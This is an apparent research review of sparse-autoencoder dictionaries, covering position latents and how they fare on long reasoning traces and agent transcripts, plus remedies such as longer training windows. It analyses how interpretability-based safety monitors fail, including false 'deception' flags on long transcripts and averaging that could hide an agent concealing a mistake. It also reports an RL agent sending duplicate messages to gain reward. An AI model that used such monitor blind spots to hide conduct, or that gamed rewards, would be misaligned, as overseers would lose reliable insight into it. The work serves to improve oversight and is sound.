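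To test whether a model uses the signal in a latent, researchers have to change that signal and measure how the model's predictions change. Sun and colleagues did this for other kinds of dense latents. They steered the topic-tracking pairs, which moved the model's continuations toward the matching topic, and deleted directions that control how confident its predictions are. For position latents, they argue that use is plausible because predicting a full stop requires information about how far into the sentence the model is. Shifting the sentence-position direction and checking whether full stops become more likely would test this directly.

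Character counting is so far the only case here with both identified latents and evidence that the model uses what they encode. This makes it more plausible that the model also uses sentence and paragraph position, which likewise help predict a specific token. Position in the whole text has no such obvious use, and its latents could be by-products that the dictionary reconstructs faithfully.

### What a frequency penalty does to position latents

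Some developers now train dictionaries to avoid dense latents, so it matters whether those latents are artefacts. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on latents that are active too often. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the penalty prevented high-frequency latents from forming. With an aggressive version of the penalty, no latent was active on more than 10% of tokens across 50,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each.

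Removing the latents doesn't remove the position signal from the model's activations. McDougall and colleagues don't report where the signal went, but if position lies on a curve, the dictionary can split it among latents that are each active over a narrow range of positions. If no latent is active on more than 10% of a text's tokens, covering the text takes at least ten of them, or about twenty if two are active at a time.

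If position lies on a straight line in activation space, latents that each respond to a narrow range of positions can't cover the middle. One latent can respond to the last 10% of positions, and another, pointing the opposite way, can respond to the first 10%. If they reconstruct the position signal perfectly in those ranges and nothing represents it in between, 51% of its variance is lost. Some of that loss would appear as reconstruction error. Latents for words could represent the rest by splitting, so that one version of a latent for "the" is active early in a text and another late. Position information would then be spread across latents whose descriptions don't mention it.

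The 10% limit also holds only for texts of the tested length. A latent that is active on the last tenth of a 1,024-token text switches on at about token 922. If the position signal keeps rising linearly, the latent stays on for the rest of a longer text, so it is active on 89% of the tokens in an 8,192-token text. Counting how often each Gemma Scope 2 latent is active on longer texts would reveal such latents without interpreting them.

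McDougall and colleagues argue for the penalty on grounds of interpretability. In their automated test, a language model writes a description of a latent from example texts, then uses it to predict which other texts activate the latent. Latents that activate often score slightly worse. Position latents may also score badly, even when they track position perfectly, because the texts that activate them need not share any words or subject.

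Training two dictionaries on the same activations, one with the penalty and one without, would isolate the penalty's effect. Averaging every latent's activation at each position, as Gurnee and colleagues did for character counts, would then show whether narrow position latents had replaced the dense ones. Comparing Gemma Scope 2 with the original suite wouldn't isolate the effect, because the language models and other parts of the training loss changed too.

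### How position latents distort comparisons between texts

Researchers often compare texts by the latents they activate, and position latents can make texts look similar or different for reasons unrelated to their content. If negative product reviews tend to be longer than positive ones, a latent for late positions will activate more often on the negative ones, and a careless analyst might conclude that it represents dissatisfaction.

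The effect can be hard to rule out. For example, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Jermyn and Gurnee revisited earlier work on how a model represents the same text in different languages. They measured overlap as the number of latents active in both versions divided by the number active in at least one, and found that the overlap between translations grew with sample length.

They considered two explanations. Longer samples might share more latents unrelated to meaning, such as position latents or accidental activations. Or the model's representations might capture more of the meaning as it processes more text, and so become more alike across the two versions.

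A calculation shows why they took the first explanation seriously. Suppose two texts each activate 40 latents related to their content, and 10 of these are shared. The overlap is 10 out of 70, or 14%. If both texts also activate the same 10 position latents, the overlap rises to 20 out of 80, or 25%, though the texts are no more similar in meaning. Accidental activations can have an even larger effect if a latent counts as active when it activates on any token in the sample. If every latent were active at random on 1% of tokens, two unrelated samples of 10 tokens would overlap by about 5%, and two of 100 tokens by about 46%.

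Jermyn and Gurnee compared single sentences to separate the explanations, because sentences are about equally long throughout a paragraph. The last sentences of matching English and French paragraphs usually overlapped more than the first sentences, while the last sentences of unrelated paragraphs overlapped less than the first. Jermyn and Gurnee favour the explanation that the model's understanding becomes richer and more specific with context, which fits both results. They describe the work as preliminary, comparable to remarks at a lab meeting.

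The unrelated paragraphs are the most useful evidence about position latents, which should be active in both texts regardless of topic. If these latents mainly accumulated toward the end, unrelated last sentences should have overlapped more, but they overlapped less. Position could still explain part of that result, because latents like OpenAI's falling one are active near the start of every text and would increase the overlap between unrelated openings. But position latents should affect matching and unrelated pairs about equally, so they can't easily explain why overlap rose for matching pairs and fell for unrelated ones.

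The same baseline would help in other comparisons, where an analyst can measure the overlap between unrelated texts at the same positions and subtract it from the overlap of interest. Deleting known position latents is less reliable, because a search for dense latents misses narrow position latents, and a frequency penalty may have spread the position signal over latents that seem to be about words.

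## What does the mismatch mean for reading long reasoning traces and agent transcripts?

In a long reasoning trace or agent transcript, most tokens come later than any position in the dictionary's training data. Dictionaries for rotary models seem to degrade slowly, so their activations on these tokens may still be accurate, but researchers have rarely checked. Length also causes two problems that would remain even if reconstruction were equally good at every position. A latent that rarely activates falsely is still almost certain to do so somewhere in a long text, and a latent that seems to represent checking or concluding may partly track how late a token appears.

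### How much of a trace lies outside the window

Developers who state a training window for their reasoning-model dictionaries usually give 1,024 tokens. About 90% of a 10,000-token trace and 99% of a 100,000-token transcript fall outside a window of that size.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained a dictionary for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small open model that reasons at length before answering. They trained it on a billion tokens, half from chats and half from reasoning traces, in texts of 1,024 tokens. The model's answers in their experiments were much longer than these texts.

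| Benchmark | Average output (tokens) | Share past token 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 3,900 | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7,900 | 87% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 12,400 | 92% |

The dictionary explains 68.5% of the variance with an average of 86 active latents, but Galichin and colleagues measured this on texts of 1,024 tokens. To show that certain latents influence reasoning, they used steering, which adds a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. Amplifying one latent raised the score on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more questions out of 30. But steering uses only the decoder, so its success doesn't show that the encoder can reliably detect the latent late in a trace. A direction can influence the model at token 9,000 even if the encoder no longer detects that latent reliably there.

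Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, also used 1,024-token sequences. They trained one dictionary on a 7-billion-parameter model's activations while it reasoned at length, and another while it answered directly. The first was trained on 108 million tokens from a set of 103,000 problems, or about one sequence per problem, so the training data probably left out most of each long solution. They then suppressed individual latents by scaling down their activations as the model reasoned. Unlike steering with a fixed vector, this method relies on the encoder, so encoder errors at late positions would change the intervention. Suppressing one latent made the model write longer and more repetitive text, which put even more of the trace beyond the first 1,024 tokens.

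In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire released two dictionaries for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* and the model card describe the training data but don't give the context window. Goodfire later trained a dictionary on 3 billion activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains how the software recovers each activation's absolute position after the server splits up long inputs. The post doesn't give the context window or the error by position, but Goodfire could use the recovered positions to plot that error.

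A latent's description can be based on even shorter texts than those used to train the dictionary. For a Llama Scope dictionary trained partly on reasoning data, Neuronpedia lists a context size of 1,024 tokens but takes its example activations from 128-token prompts. Applying one of those descriptions at token 9,000 means extrapolating the dictionary from 1,024-token contexts and the description from 128-token prompts.

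### Why rare misfires matter more in long texts

Suppose a latent activates by mistake on one token in 10,000, and that misfires are independent. The chance of at least one misfire in n tokens is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

This is about 10% for 1,024 tokens and more than 99.99% for 100,000. The table compares this latent with one that misfires a hundred times less often.

| Length of text (tokens) | One misfire per 10,000 tokens | One misfire per million tokens |
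|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 9.7% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 9.5% |

A monitor that flags a transcript whenever a "deception" latent activates could appear accurate on short texts but flag nearly every long transcript. If it uses 100 latents that each misfire once per 10,000 tokens, it will record about 1,000 false activations in a 100,000-token transcript.

Confirming with 95% confidence that a latent misfires less than once per million tokens takes about 3 million tokens, even if it never misfires on any of them. A typical evaluation on 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens contains only 2.1 million tokens, none of them past position 1,024.

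Real misfires tend to cluster, because whatever triggers one often recurs within a passage. If they came in runs of ten, one misfire per 10,000 tokens would mean one run per 100,000 tokens. A 100,000-token transcript would then have about a 63% chance of containing any misfire, and a reader could dismiss a whole run at once. However, the calculation assumes that misfires are equally common at every position, and they can become far more common outside the training window, as they did in the GPT-2 dictionaries.

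### When a behaviour latent partly tracks position

A reasoning trace usually restates the problem, works through it, checks the result and then concludes. A latent whose activation increases with token position will therefore be more active during checking and concluding, even if it has nothing to do with either. Dictionaries do contain position latents, so this is a realistic concern.

In the invented example below, a latent activates at 1 on every step in the first half of a trace and at 3 on every step in the second half. Checking is more common in the second half.

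| Part of the trace | Checking steps | Other steps | Activation at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 10 | 90 | 1 |
| Second half | 40 | 60 | 3 |
| Average activation over the whole trace | 2.6 | 1.8 | |

Across the whole trace, the latent is 44% more active on checking steps than on other steps, so a search for checking latents could easily select it. But within each half of the trace, it is equally active on checking steps and other steps.

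Sparse training may make such mistakes more likely. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) model a reasoning activation as two parts. One is a stable cue along a single direction, such as the presence of the word "wait". The other is the reasoning itself, which spreads over many directions because it varies with each problem and its wording. They prove that a sparsity penalty on the size of the latents' activations removes most of the second part, even if the dictionary contains every direction needed to represent it.

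For example, suppose the cue and the varied part each have a squared length of 1, and the varied part is spread evenly over 100 directions, so its typical size along each is 0.1. If the penalty lowers every value by 0.2 and sets values below 0.2 to zero, the cue falls from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length, while the varied part keeps only about 1%.

Ma and colleagues made their argument about cue words, but it should also apply to token position if the model stores position along a stable direction. A dictionary could then represent "late in the trace" well and "checking the algebra" badly, even though the two occur together.

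Their experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they selected the 100 latents that differed most between reasoning and other text, then inserted a few of the words that most activate each latent into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrased real reasoning so that they no longer activated. No latent passed all the tests. The criteria are strict because they require a single latent to respond to reasoning in any wording, and a group of latents might do better.

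Inserting words tests whether a latent responds to vocabulary, but a latent could pass that test and still respond to position. The selection step can also favour latents because the texts differ in length. Ma and colleagues score each text by the latent's highest activation on any token, partly to reduce the influence of length. The maximum is less sensitive to length than a sum, but it still tends to rise with the number of tokens. If the activations were random noise from a normal distribution, the expected maximum would be 3.2 standard deviations for 1,000 tokens and 3.9 for 10,000. If one group of texts is longer, noise alone would therefore tend to give it a higher score.

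### Dictionaries for reasoning steps

Some researchers train dictionaries on whole steps of reasoning, because one token rarely shows what a model is doing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, split traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 into roughly sentence-long steps. They gave the model each question with its full response and recorded one activation per step, at the delimiter token that separates steps. The activations include late positions that 1,024-token texts don't reach. Recording at the same token each time also removes differences due to which word is being read.

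Zhang and colleagues compared steps from responses under 1,000 tokens with steps from responses over 8,000. The decoder directions of the most active latents for the two groups formed separate clusters, with weak separation in early layers and clearer separation in middle and late ones. They conclude that the dictionary captures response length.

The separation between steps from short and long responses may reflect token position. Every step from a short response lies in the first 1,000 tokens, while at least 87% of the text in a long response comes later. A latent that tracked only whether a token came after the first 1,000 would therefore separate the two groups well. The separation could also reflect difficulty, because harder questions tend to get longer responses, or behaviour, because long responses contain more checking and more changes of approach. Zhang and colleagues did not compare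 steps at matching positions, so their result is consistent with all three explanations.

Their steering experiments are better evidence that some directions are involved in behaviour. Changing the strength of a checking direction moved the number of checking steps on AIME 2025 questions between 58.6 and 166.9, compared with 90.5 without steering. But steering also changed response length, and longer responses have room for more checks, so the number of checks per 1,000 tokens would be more informative.

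A second experiment partly avoids this problem. Steering with a direction linked to confidence reduced checking steps by 63%, from 90.5 to 33.8, and changes of approach by 83%, from 35.5 to 5.9. If steering had only shortened the responses evenly, both would have fallen by the same percentage. But it might have removed mostly late text, where changes of approach could be more common, so the position of each step still matters.

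*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of step-level model. A small transformer takes the earlier steps and the current one as input, and compresses the current step into a sparse vector. A second transformer then reconstructs the step from that vector and the earlier text. Because the second transformer already has the earlier text, the vector needs to contain only what is new. This could be useful in long traces, where an ordinary dictionary has to represent the accumulated context again at every token.

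Yang and colleagues tested what simple classifiers could predict from these vectors. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the error in predicting step length was about 2, compared with 26 for the better of two methods based on token-level dictionaries. The gain in predicting correctness was much smaller, with 79% to 81% accuracy against 74%. On the harder MATH-500, the token-level method was slightly more accurate, at 86.9% against 86.2% for the better step-level model.

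Because the vectors encode step length so precisely, a correctness classifier could be relying on length if wrong steps tend to be longer. Training a classifier on length alone would show how much accuracy length provides. Yang and colleagues also suggest that language models have some information about whether a step will be correct before they generate it. But their encoder takes the finished step as input, so its accuracy can't show what information the model had beforehand.

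### A position-matched control

Researchers can separate the effects of behaviour from those of position by holding one constant and varying the other. The right comparison depends on what the latent seems to represent.

| Supposed meaning of the latent | Comparison | Result that points to position |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Steps at tokens 200 to 900 in short and long responses | The difference disappears |
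| Checking | Checking steps and other steps within the same 500-token stretch | The difference disappears |
| Concluding | Token 1,900 in a trace of 2,000 tokens and in one of 12,000 | The latent is equally active in both |

A test of response length should compare short and long responses to the same questions, so that difficulty stays the same. If a difference remains, it would be more interesting than Zhang and colleagues' original result, because it would mean the model represents something early on that predicts how long its answer will be.

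To make this comparison, the analyst needs labels for each step. Zhang and colleagues found that three language models and a simple keyword search agreed with one another on more than 85% of steps, so automatic labels are probably good enough for this check. The analyst would calculate the difference within each stretch and then average them. In the invented example above, that average is zero.

The control should also use the same traces at every position. Otherwise the short traces, which mostly answer easier problems, will be missing at later positions, and the activation of a latent for difficulty will appear to rise with position.

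Comparisons should also stay within the prompt, the reasoning or the final answer, because Goodfire found that R1's active latents change sharply between these parts. The answer always comes last, so a latent for its format would look like a latent for late positions. R1 also seems to treat the opening phrase of its reasoning, such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about", as part of the prompt. More than 95% of its English traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire also found unusually large activations near the end of this opening, so removing only the first token would miss them.

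### Averaging over a whole turn

Anthropic says its researchers look for transcripts with worrying behaviour, identify the latents active in them, and can then use those latents to monitor other transcripts. Shorter lists of latents would be useful for this work because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations, many of them related to grammar or individual words.

Der and colleagues reduce this number by averaging before they apply the dictionary. For a turn T, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, they compute

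x̄ = (1/|T|) Σ xₜ

where |T| is the number of tokens in the turn and xₜ is the activation at token t. They then train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on these averages, with 32,768 latents and an average of 128 active at once. A 1,000-token turn therefore gives about 128 latent activations instead of 128,000. The idea is that word-level details differ from token to token and mostly cancel out, while the topic, tone and purpose of the message remain.

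They compared this with a per-token dictionary of the same size and with a nested dictionary, which uses all its latents to reconstruct single tokens but only half of them to reconstruct turn averages. The errors below are divided by the average squared length of the input vectors, so always outputting zero would give an error of 1.

| Dictionary | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
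|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The turn-averaged dictionary reconstructs single tokens worse than outputting zero would, so it can't be used to locate a behaviour within a turn. The per-token dictionary's error more than doubles when it is applied to turn averages, even though each average is made from the kind of activations it was trained on.

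Der and colleagues also tested how well the latents' written descriptions characterise a turn. In one test, a language model used the descriptions to pick the right turn out of ten. It was correct 95.0% of the time with the per-token dictionary, whose latents were ranked by their highest activation, and 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged dictionary. Descriptions of per-token latents often mention specific words, which makes a text easy to recognise.

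When the judge instead had to say which list described the turn's general characteristics more completely, it preferred the turn-averaged list in 79.7% of comparisons with the same per-token list (Anthropic's summary gives 77%). In a separate check of four judge set-ups, the preference ranged from 67.8% to 84.4% in three and was 50.6% in the fourth, where the researchers had supplied the start of the judge's answer. I trust the direction of the result more than its size because the figure depends on the judge.

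The evidence for long texts is much weaker. Der and colleagues also ran the turn-averaged dictionary on the documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens described earlier, treating each as a single turn. Its labels covered two topics that the per-token list had missed, macroeconomics in the financial document and computer graphics in the research paper. But they chose these two examples from about 50 documents, and they do not report reconstruction error for long documents, either overall or by position. Anthropic's statement that the improvement extends to turns 150 times the average training length therefore rests only on examples.

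Averaging also keeps the position signal, as it keeps the topic, because the signal changes slowly along a text and is nearly the same for all tokens in a late turn. A dictionary trained on turn averages might be more likely to mix position with behaviour, because its latents have less word-level detail to represent. A short turn at token 40,000 would test this better than a 30,000-token document, and it is closer to what an agent transcript contains.

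Averaging over a whole transcript can also obscure brief events. If an agent spends 500 tokens hiding a mistake in a 30,000-token transcript, those tokens make up only 1.7% of the average, and the corresponding latent could easily fall outside the 128 that remain active. Averaging each turn separately reduces the problem, but not for a short event inside a long turn.

The method saves the most work in attribution graphs, which show how latents influence one another and the model's output. Each active latent is a node. Der and colleagues estimate that a conversation with 10 turns and 250 tokens, analysed at four layers, has about 128,000 possible nodes with a per-token dictionary:

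250 × 4 × 128 = 128,000

With one set of latents per turn, there are about 5,000:

10 × 4 × 128 = 5,120

For a 30,000-token transcript with 100 turns, the same formulas give about 15 million and 51,000 nodes. The real graph for a 14-turn conversation had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million connections, which automatic pruning cut to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 connections.

Der and colleagues checked the strongest connections in 36,000 tests, changing one latent and measuring the effect on another, on conversations of two, four and six turns. The estimated effects agreed well with the measured ones, but less well as conversations got longer. Der and colleagues suggest that a longer conversation gives latents more ways to interact that a linear estimate leaves out. If so, graphs of agent transcripts with hundreds of turns could be small enough to read but less accurate.

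### Dictionaries on agent transcripts

One of the largest published uses of dictionaries on agent transcripts avoids late token positions by splitting the transcripts into short spans. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to play Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate. Each game record is about 50,000 tokens long. They cut the records into 1,024-token spans that start 512 tokens apart, ran Gemma 3 on each span, and read its activations with a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary.

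A 50,000-token record gives about 97 overlapping spans, and no token is ever past position 1,024. The results therefore don't measure how well the dictionary works at later positions. Because the record is cut into spans, Gemma also can't connect a betrayal to a promise made 20,000 tokens earlier. Gemma was processing another model's transcript, so the latents describe the text, not the internal state of the agent that wrote it.

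The approach did find useful local patterns. One latent tracked duplicate messages, which the agent sent because each message earned a small reward. Another showed that the agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A keyword search confirmed both patterns. A latent for correctly ending a phase of the game diverged between two training runs three batches before the rewards did.

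Yan and colleagues also asked language models to summarise the full records and suggest how the agent had changed. The summaries described broader strategies, such as offering pacts while planning an attack, whereas the latents showed habits such as adopting a Napoleonic persona. They think the difference is partly because they read latents only on the agent's own messages. The 1,024-token spans are probably another reason.

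In the automated test, 90% of the hypotheses based on grouped latents helped a judge tell early training from late, compared with 21% of those based on summaries. But each sample was only 250 tokens long, which favours habits visible in a few sentences over strategies that develop over a game. Yan and colleagues make a similar point about their human study and suggest dictionaries with longer context windows as future work.

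Their scores for whole games may also depend on length. They combined each latent's activations in four ways: whether it was active at all, its highest value, its average and its sum. If games became longer during training, all but the average would tend to rise, even if the agent behaved the same way.

AI developers also use dictionaries in their own safety evaluations. Anthropic says it used contrasting prompts to isolate relevant groups of latents for the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, its published safety report on that model. Its short description doesn't include the length of the transcripts or any check at late token positions.

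The content of agent transcripts may cause larger errors than their length does. When Der and colleagues trained dictionaries only on assistant messages, the error was 1.5 to 3 times as high on user messages as on assistant messages from the same conversations. Adding user messages to the training data removed most of the gap. By comparison, Llama Scope's error rose by 12% at eight times its training length. The error logs and file listings in an agent transcript differ from assistant messages even more than user messages do.

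## What can reduce the mismatch, and at what cost?

The most direct remedy is to train on longer texts, and mixing text lengths keeps the extra computation small. Fine-tuning a finished dictionary takes even less computation, but it was proposed without being tested. Other corrections, such as resetting thresholds or subtracting the average activation at each position, fix only part of the problem and can hide things a reader would want to see. Some newer dictionaries use token order. They follow information that lasts through a passage better than standard dictionaries do, but they don't reconstruct activations any better.

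### Longer training windows

Suppose a developer trains a dictionary on 500 million activations, the number used in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. Those activations come from about 488,000 documents if each window is 1,024 tokens long, but only about 15,000 if each is 32,768. A topic that occurs in one document in 10,000 would then appear in about 49 documents with the shorter windows and one or two with the longer ones. One or two documents are probably too few for the dictionary to learn a latent for the topic.

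Taking more tokens from each document doesn't make up for using fewer documents, because the extra tokens repeat much of the same information. Lubana and colleagues approximated each activation as a weighted sum of the activations before it, and 500 earlier tokens accounted for up to 80% of its variance. In Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, 500 random vectors would account for only about 22%.

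A developer can keep the variety by running the model on 488,000 long documents and saving the activations at 1,024 random positions in each. The dictionary still trains on 500 million activations, which take up no more disk space than before, but the language model has to process 16 billion tokens. The table compares this with some compromises that need less computation. The computation column is an estimate for Llama-3.1-8B and covers only the language model's forward passes.

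| Training texts | Documents | Tokens processed | Relative computation | Activations past token 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens each | 488,000 | 0.5 billion | 1 | 0% |
| 32,768 tokens each | 15,000 | 0.5 billion | 1.5 | 97% |
| Six lengths from 1,024 to 32,768, with equal token totals | 160,000 | 0.5 billion | 1.2 | 67% |
| 32,768 tokens each, keeping 1,024 positions | 488,000 | 16 billion | 48 | 97% |
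| 90% of activations from the first row's method, 10% from the fourth's | 488,000 | 2 billion | 5.7 | 10% |

The fourth option takes 48 times as much computation as the first, not 32, because attention takes more computation per token in a long text. Llama-3.1-8B needs about 16 billion operations per token for its weights, plus about 0.5 million for each earlier token it attends to. Attention therefore adds 2% to the computation in a 1,024-token text and about 50% in a 32,768-token text. On a graphics card that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the first option takes about six hours and the fourth about eleven days.

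Collecting the activations from long texts takes 4 × 10²⁰ operations. That is a lot for one dictionary but not for a large suite, because a single pass through the model can supply activations for every layer. Training 256 dictionaries of Llama Scope's sizes on 500 million activations each would take slightly more, about 5 × 10²⁰ operations.

Training on longer windows exposes the dictionary to higher position indices and more preceding text. It fixes the mismatch in content only if the long documents resemble the ones people will later analyse. For example, a developer who fills the windows with novels and court rulings still has no server logs in the training data. Finding 488,000 suitable long documents may be harder than paying for the computation.

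### Varying the length of training texts

The setup in the third row of the table seems the best default for a small budget. It keeps about a third of the documents and takes two thirds of the activations from past token 1,024. However, only 8% come from the last half of the longest texts, so the autoencoder gets little training on the far end of the window.

Varying the length doesn't help if the maximum stays the same. If lengths are spread evenly between 1 and 1,024 tokens, only 25% of activations come from the second half of the window, compared with 50% when every text is full length.

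For GPT-2, starting each 128-token passage at a random position index between 0 and 896 takes even less compute. The model processes no more tokens than before, and the dictionary trains on activations that cover every position embedding. At layer 0, this would close the gap completely, since the input there contains only the token and position embeddings. At later layers, the dictionary would still miss the effect of longer preceding text, and GPT-2 may behave oddly on a passage that starts at index 700. This would not help a purely rotary model, because its activations don't change with the starting index.

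### Fine-tuning on long texts

Fine-tuning briefly continues training a finished dictionary on activations from long texts. Chughtai and Lau suggested it for GPT-2's layer 0. He and colleagues suggested it for Llama Scope and expected that very little would be enough, but left it for future work.

A run on 10 million activations, 2% of the original 500 million, could take 1,024 positions from each of about 9,800 documents of 32,768 tokens. The model would process 320 million tokens, which would take about as much compute as collecting the original short-text activations. It is unclear whether 10 million activations would be enough.

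Removing Llama Scope's entire 12% increase in error would only lower its error near token 8,192 from 0.0086 to about 0.0077. The improvement in GPT-2 could be very large, but fine-tuning would have to add latents for the missing positions and stop hundreds of unrelated latents from activating.

Fine-tuning can also change what the latents respond to. Descriptions written for the original dictionary may then be wrong, and latents for subjects missing from the long texts may get worse. Mixing short texts into the fine-tuning data would limit these problems. Comparing each latent's activations on the same short texts before and after fine-tuning would show which descriptions need rewriting.

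A fair test requires fine-tuning a second copy of the dictionary on 1,024-token excerpts from the same long documents. If both copies improve equally on long inputs, the original problem came from the kind of text rather than its length.

### Resetting thresholds by position

Llama Scope uses the same activation threshold at every position, which let its L0 rise from 50 to 55 on long texts. A developer could bring L0 back to 50 by calculating a separate threshold for each range of positions. This requires some forward passes on long texts but no training.

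It would make L0 comparable between early and late tokens, but it would probably make reconstruction worse. If the five extra latents are useful, Llama Scope's 12% increase in error would become roughly 15% without them, by the earlier estimate.

Higher thresholds make more sense for GPT-2, where many of the extra activations are false. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.2 would remove all 300 false activations of 0.1. It would also remove any real activation below 0.2, and it couldn't restore the missing position information.

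Thresholds that vary with position also make latents harder to interpret. A latent with the same value at tokens 500 and 9,000 could count as active at one and inactive at the other. If later tokens really carry more features, forcing L0 back to 50 would hide this. Lubana and colleagues object to standard dictionaries partly because these are built on the assumption that sparsity is constant along a text, and resetting the thresholds would enforce that assumption more strictly.

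### Subtracting the average activation at each position

Another approach is to average the activations at each position i over many texts, subtract this average μ(i) before the encoder and add it back after the decoder:

x̂ = SAE(x − μ(i)) + μ(i)

At GPT-2's layer 0, each activation is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, x = e(t) + p(i). If the mix of tokens is the same at every position, subtracting each position's mean activation removes the position embedding exactly, and the dictionary has to represent only the tokens. The dictionary needs to be trained on these centred activations, since existing dictionaries were trained on uncentred ones.

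The averages take little memory for GPT-2, which has only 1,024 positions. Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072, so a full table for one layer would contain 537 million numbers. Averaging over blocks of 128 neighbouring positions would cut this to about 4 million and lose little information if the signal changes slowly with position.

Because the method adds the average back, the language model still receives its position signal. The latents lack that signal, so they don't show a reader when the model uses it. In GPT-2, attention relies on the position embeddings to find nearby tokens, but an attribution graph built from these latents would have no node for that information. It would also have no node for the oversized activation at the first token, which later tokens attend to by default. The latents would mostly retain counts that restart at each line or sentence, because those counts don't depend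 on position in the whole text.

The average can also reflect content that tends to occur at a certain point. For example, if a direction has the value 1 on checking steps and 0 elsewhere, and checking makes up 10% of steps early in a reasoning trace and 40% late in it, the direction's average rises from 0.1 to 0.4.

| Part of the trace | Average to subtract | Value left on a checking step | Value left on other steps |
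|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Late | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

A latent with a threshold of 0.7 would detect the early checks and miss all the late ones. Computing the averages on passages from random points in ordinary documents would reduce this problem.

Subtracting the average at each position also removes only what all texts share there. In a rotary model, most of the difference between token 500 and token 50,000 may come from the particular document, and the average contains almost none of that. The method therefore looks useful for GPT-2 but much less useful for current models.

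### Dictionaries that use token order

The remedies so far keep the standard dictionary, which encodes each activation separately. A 2024 forum post argued that this wastes information. Each token in a text produces an activation, but standard training shuffles these activations as if they were unrelated. In a long Chinese passage, the dictionary has to represent "this is Chinese" again at every token, although the previous tokens made it nearly certain. The post suggested letting the dictionary use information from earlier tokens, for example through attention.

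Repetition takes up some of the limited number of active latents. If a dictionary has 20 active latents per token and five of them describe a topic, language and style that stay the same, a quarter of them repeat information from earlier tokens. In Lubana and colleagues' formal version of this point, the standard loss is a sum of separate terms for each token, which in statistical terms means assuming that the latents at one token are independent of those at every other.

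Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the standard encoder and changed the training loss. They set aside 20% of the latents as "high-level" and trained them to stay similar between neighbouring tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂_high‖² + ‖x − x̂_all‖² + α·C

Here x̂_high is the reconstruction from the high-level latents alone, and x̂_all is the one from all latents. The term C compares pairs of neighbouring tokens taken from many texts. If sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the high-level latents at the second token of pair i and the first token of pair j, each pair contributes

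−log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

and C also includes the same comparison in the other direction. The denominator keeps the latents from simply being the same everywhere. With two pairs, the expression is 0.69 if all the tokens have identical latents, but 0.31 if neighbours match perfectly and the two pairs have nothing in common.

On Gemma 2 2B, this dictionary explained 75% of the variance, compared with 75% and 76% for two standard designs, and its high-level latents changed more smoothly along a text. In a variant for Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random earlier token fewer than 25 positions back. The latents then became better at identifying which question a token came from (by 0.11) and worse at identifying parts of speech (by 0.10), while reconstruction did not change.

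Smooth latents can still track length. In a set of safety conversations, Bhalla and colleagues found that latents for formal language and transition phrases were more active on the answers people rejected than on those they chose. They attributed this to length, since rejected answers averaged 49 tokens and chosen ones 38.

Lubana and colleagues changed the dictionary itself. Their version uses attention over earlier tokens to compute a predictable part p, then encodes what is left as a sparse novel part n:

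loss = ‖x − D(p + n)‖² + λ·S(n)

The sparsity penalty applies only to n, so information carried over from the context doesn't count toward it. The predictable part had a similarity score of 0.75 with the slowly changing component of the model's activations, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for standard dictionaries.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* uses a simpler memory. Each latent has an ordinary sparse activation aₜ and a running state hₜ, and the decoder reconstructs the model's activation from the states:

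hₜ = r·hₜ₋₁ + (1 − r)·aₜ

Training sets the persistence coefficient r separately for each latent, up to a maximum of 0.999. A latent with r near 0 follows the current token, while one with r near 1 averages over many tokens. The other two designs require the developer to decide in advance which part of the dictionary should change slowly, but this one doesn't.

### What token order adds

Using token order seems to improve the readability of slow information more than it improves reconstruction. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, adding a weighted copy of the previous token's latents to a standard reconstruction removed 0.6% to 0.9% of the error for Pythia-160M and about 0.4% for Gemma 2 2B. Using latents from 16 tokens back removed only about 0.02% for Gemma. Attention could extract more than this simple method, but these results give little reason to expect a large gain.

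The same paper compares all three designs on Gemma 2 2B, with 500 million training activations each.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (BatchTopK) | 73% | None |
| Temporal | 70% | Activations in pairs, so smaller batches for the same memory |
| Predictable and novel parts | 62% | About 1.07 billion more weights |
| Persistent | 73% | Contiguous text during training |

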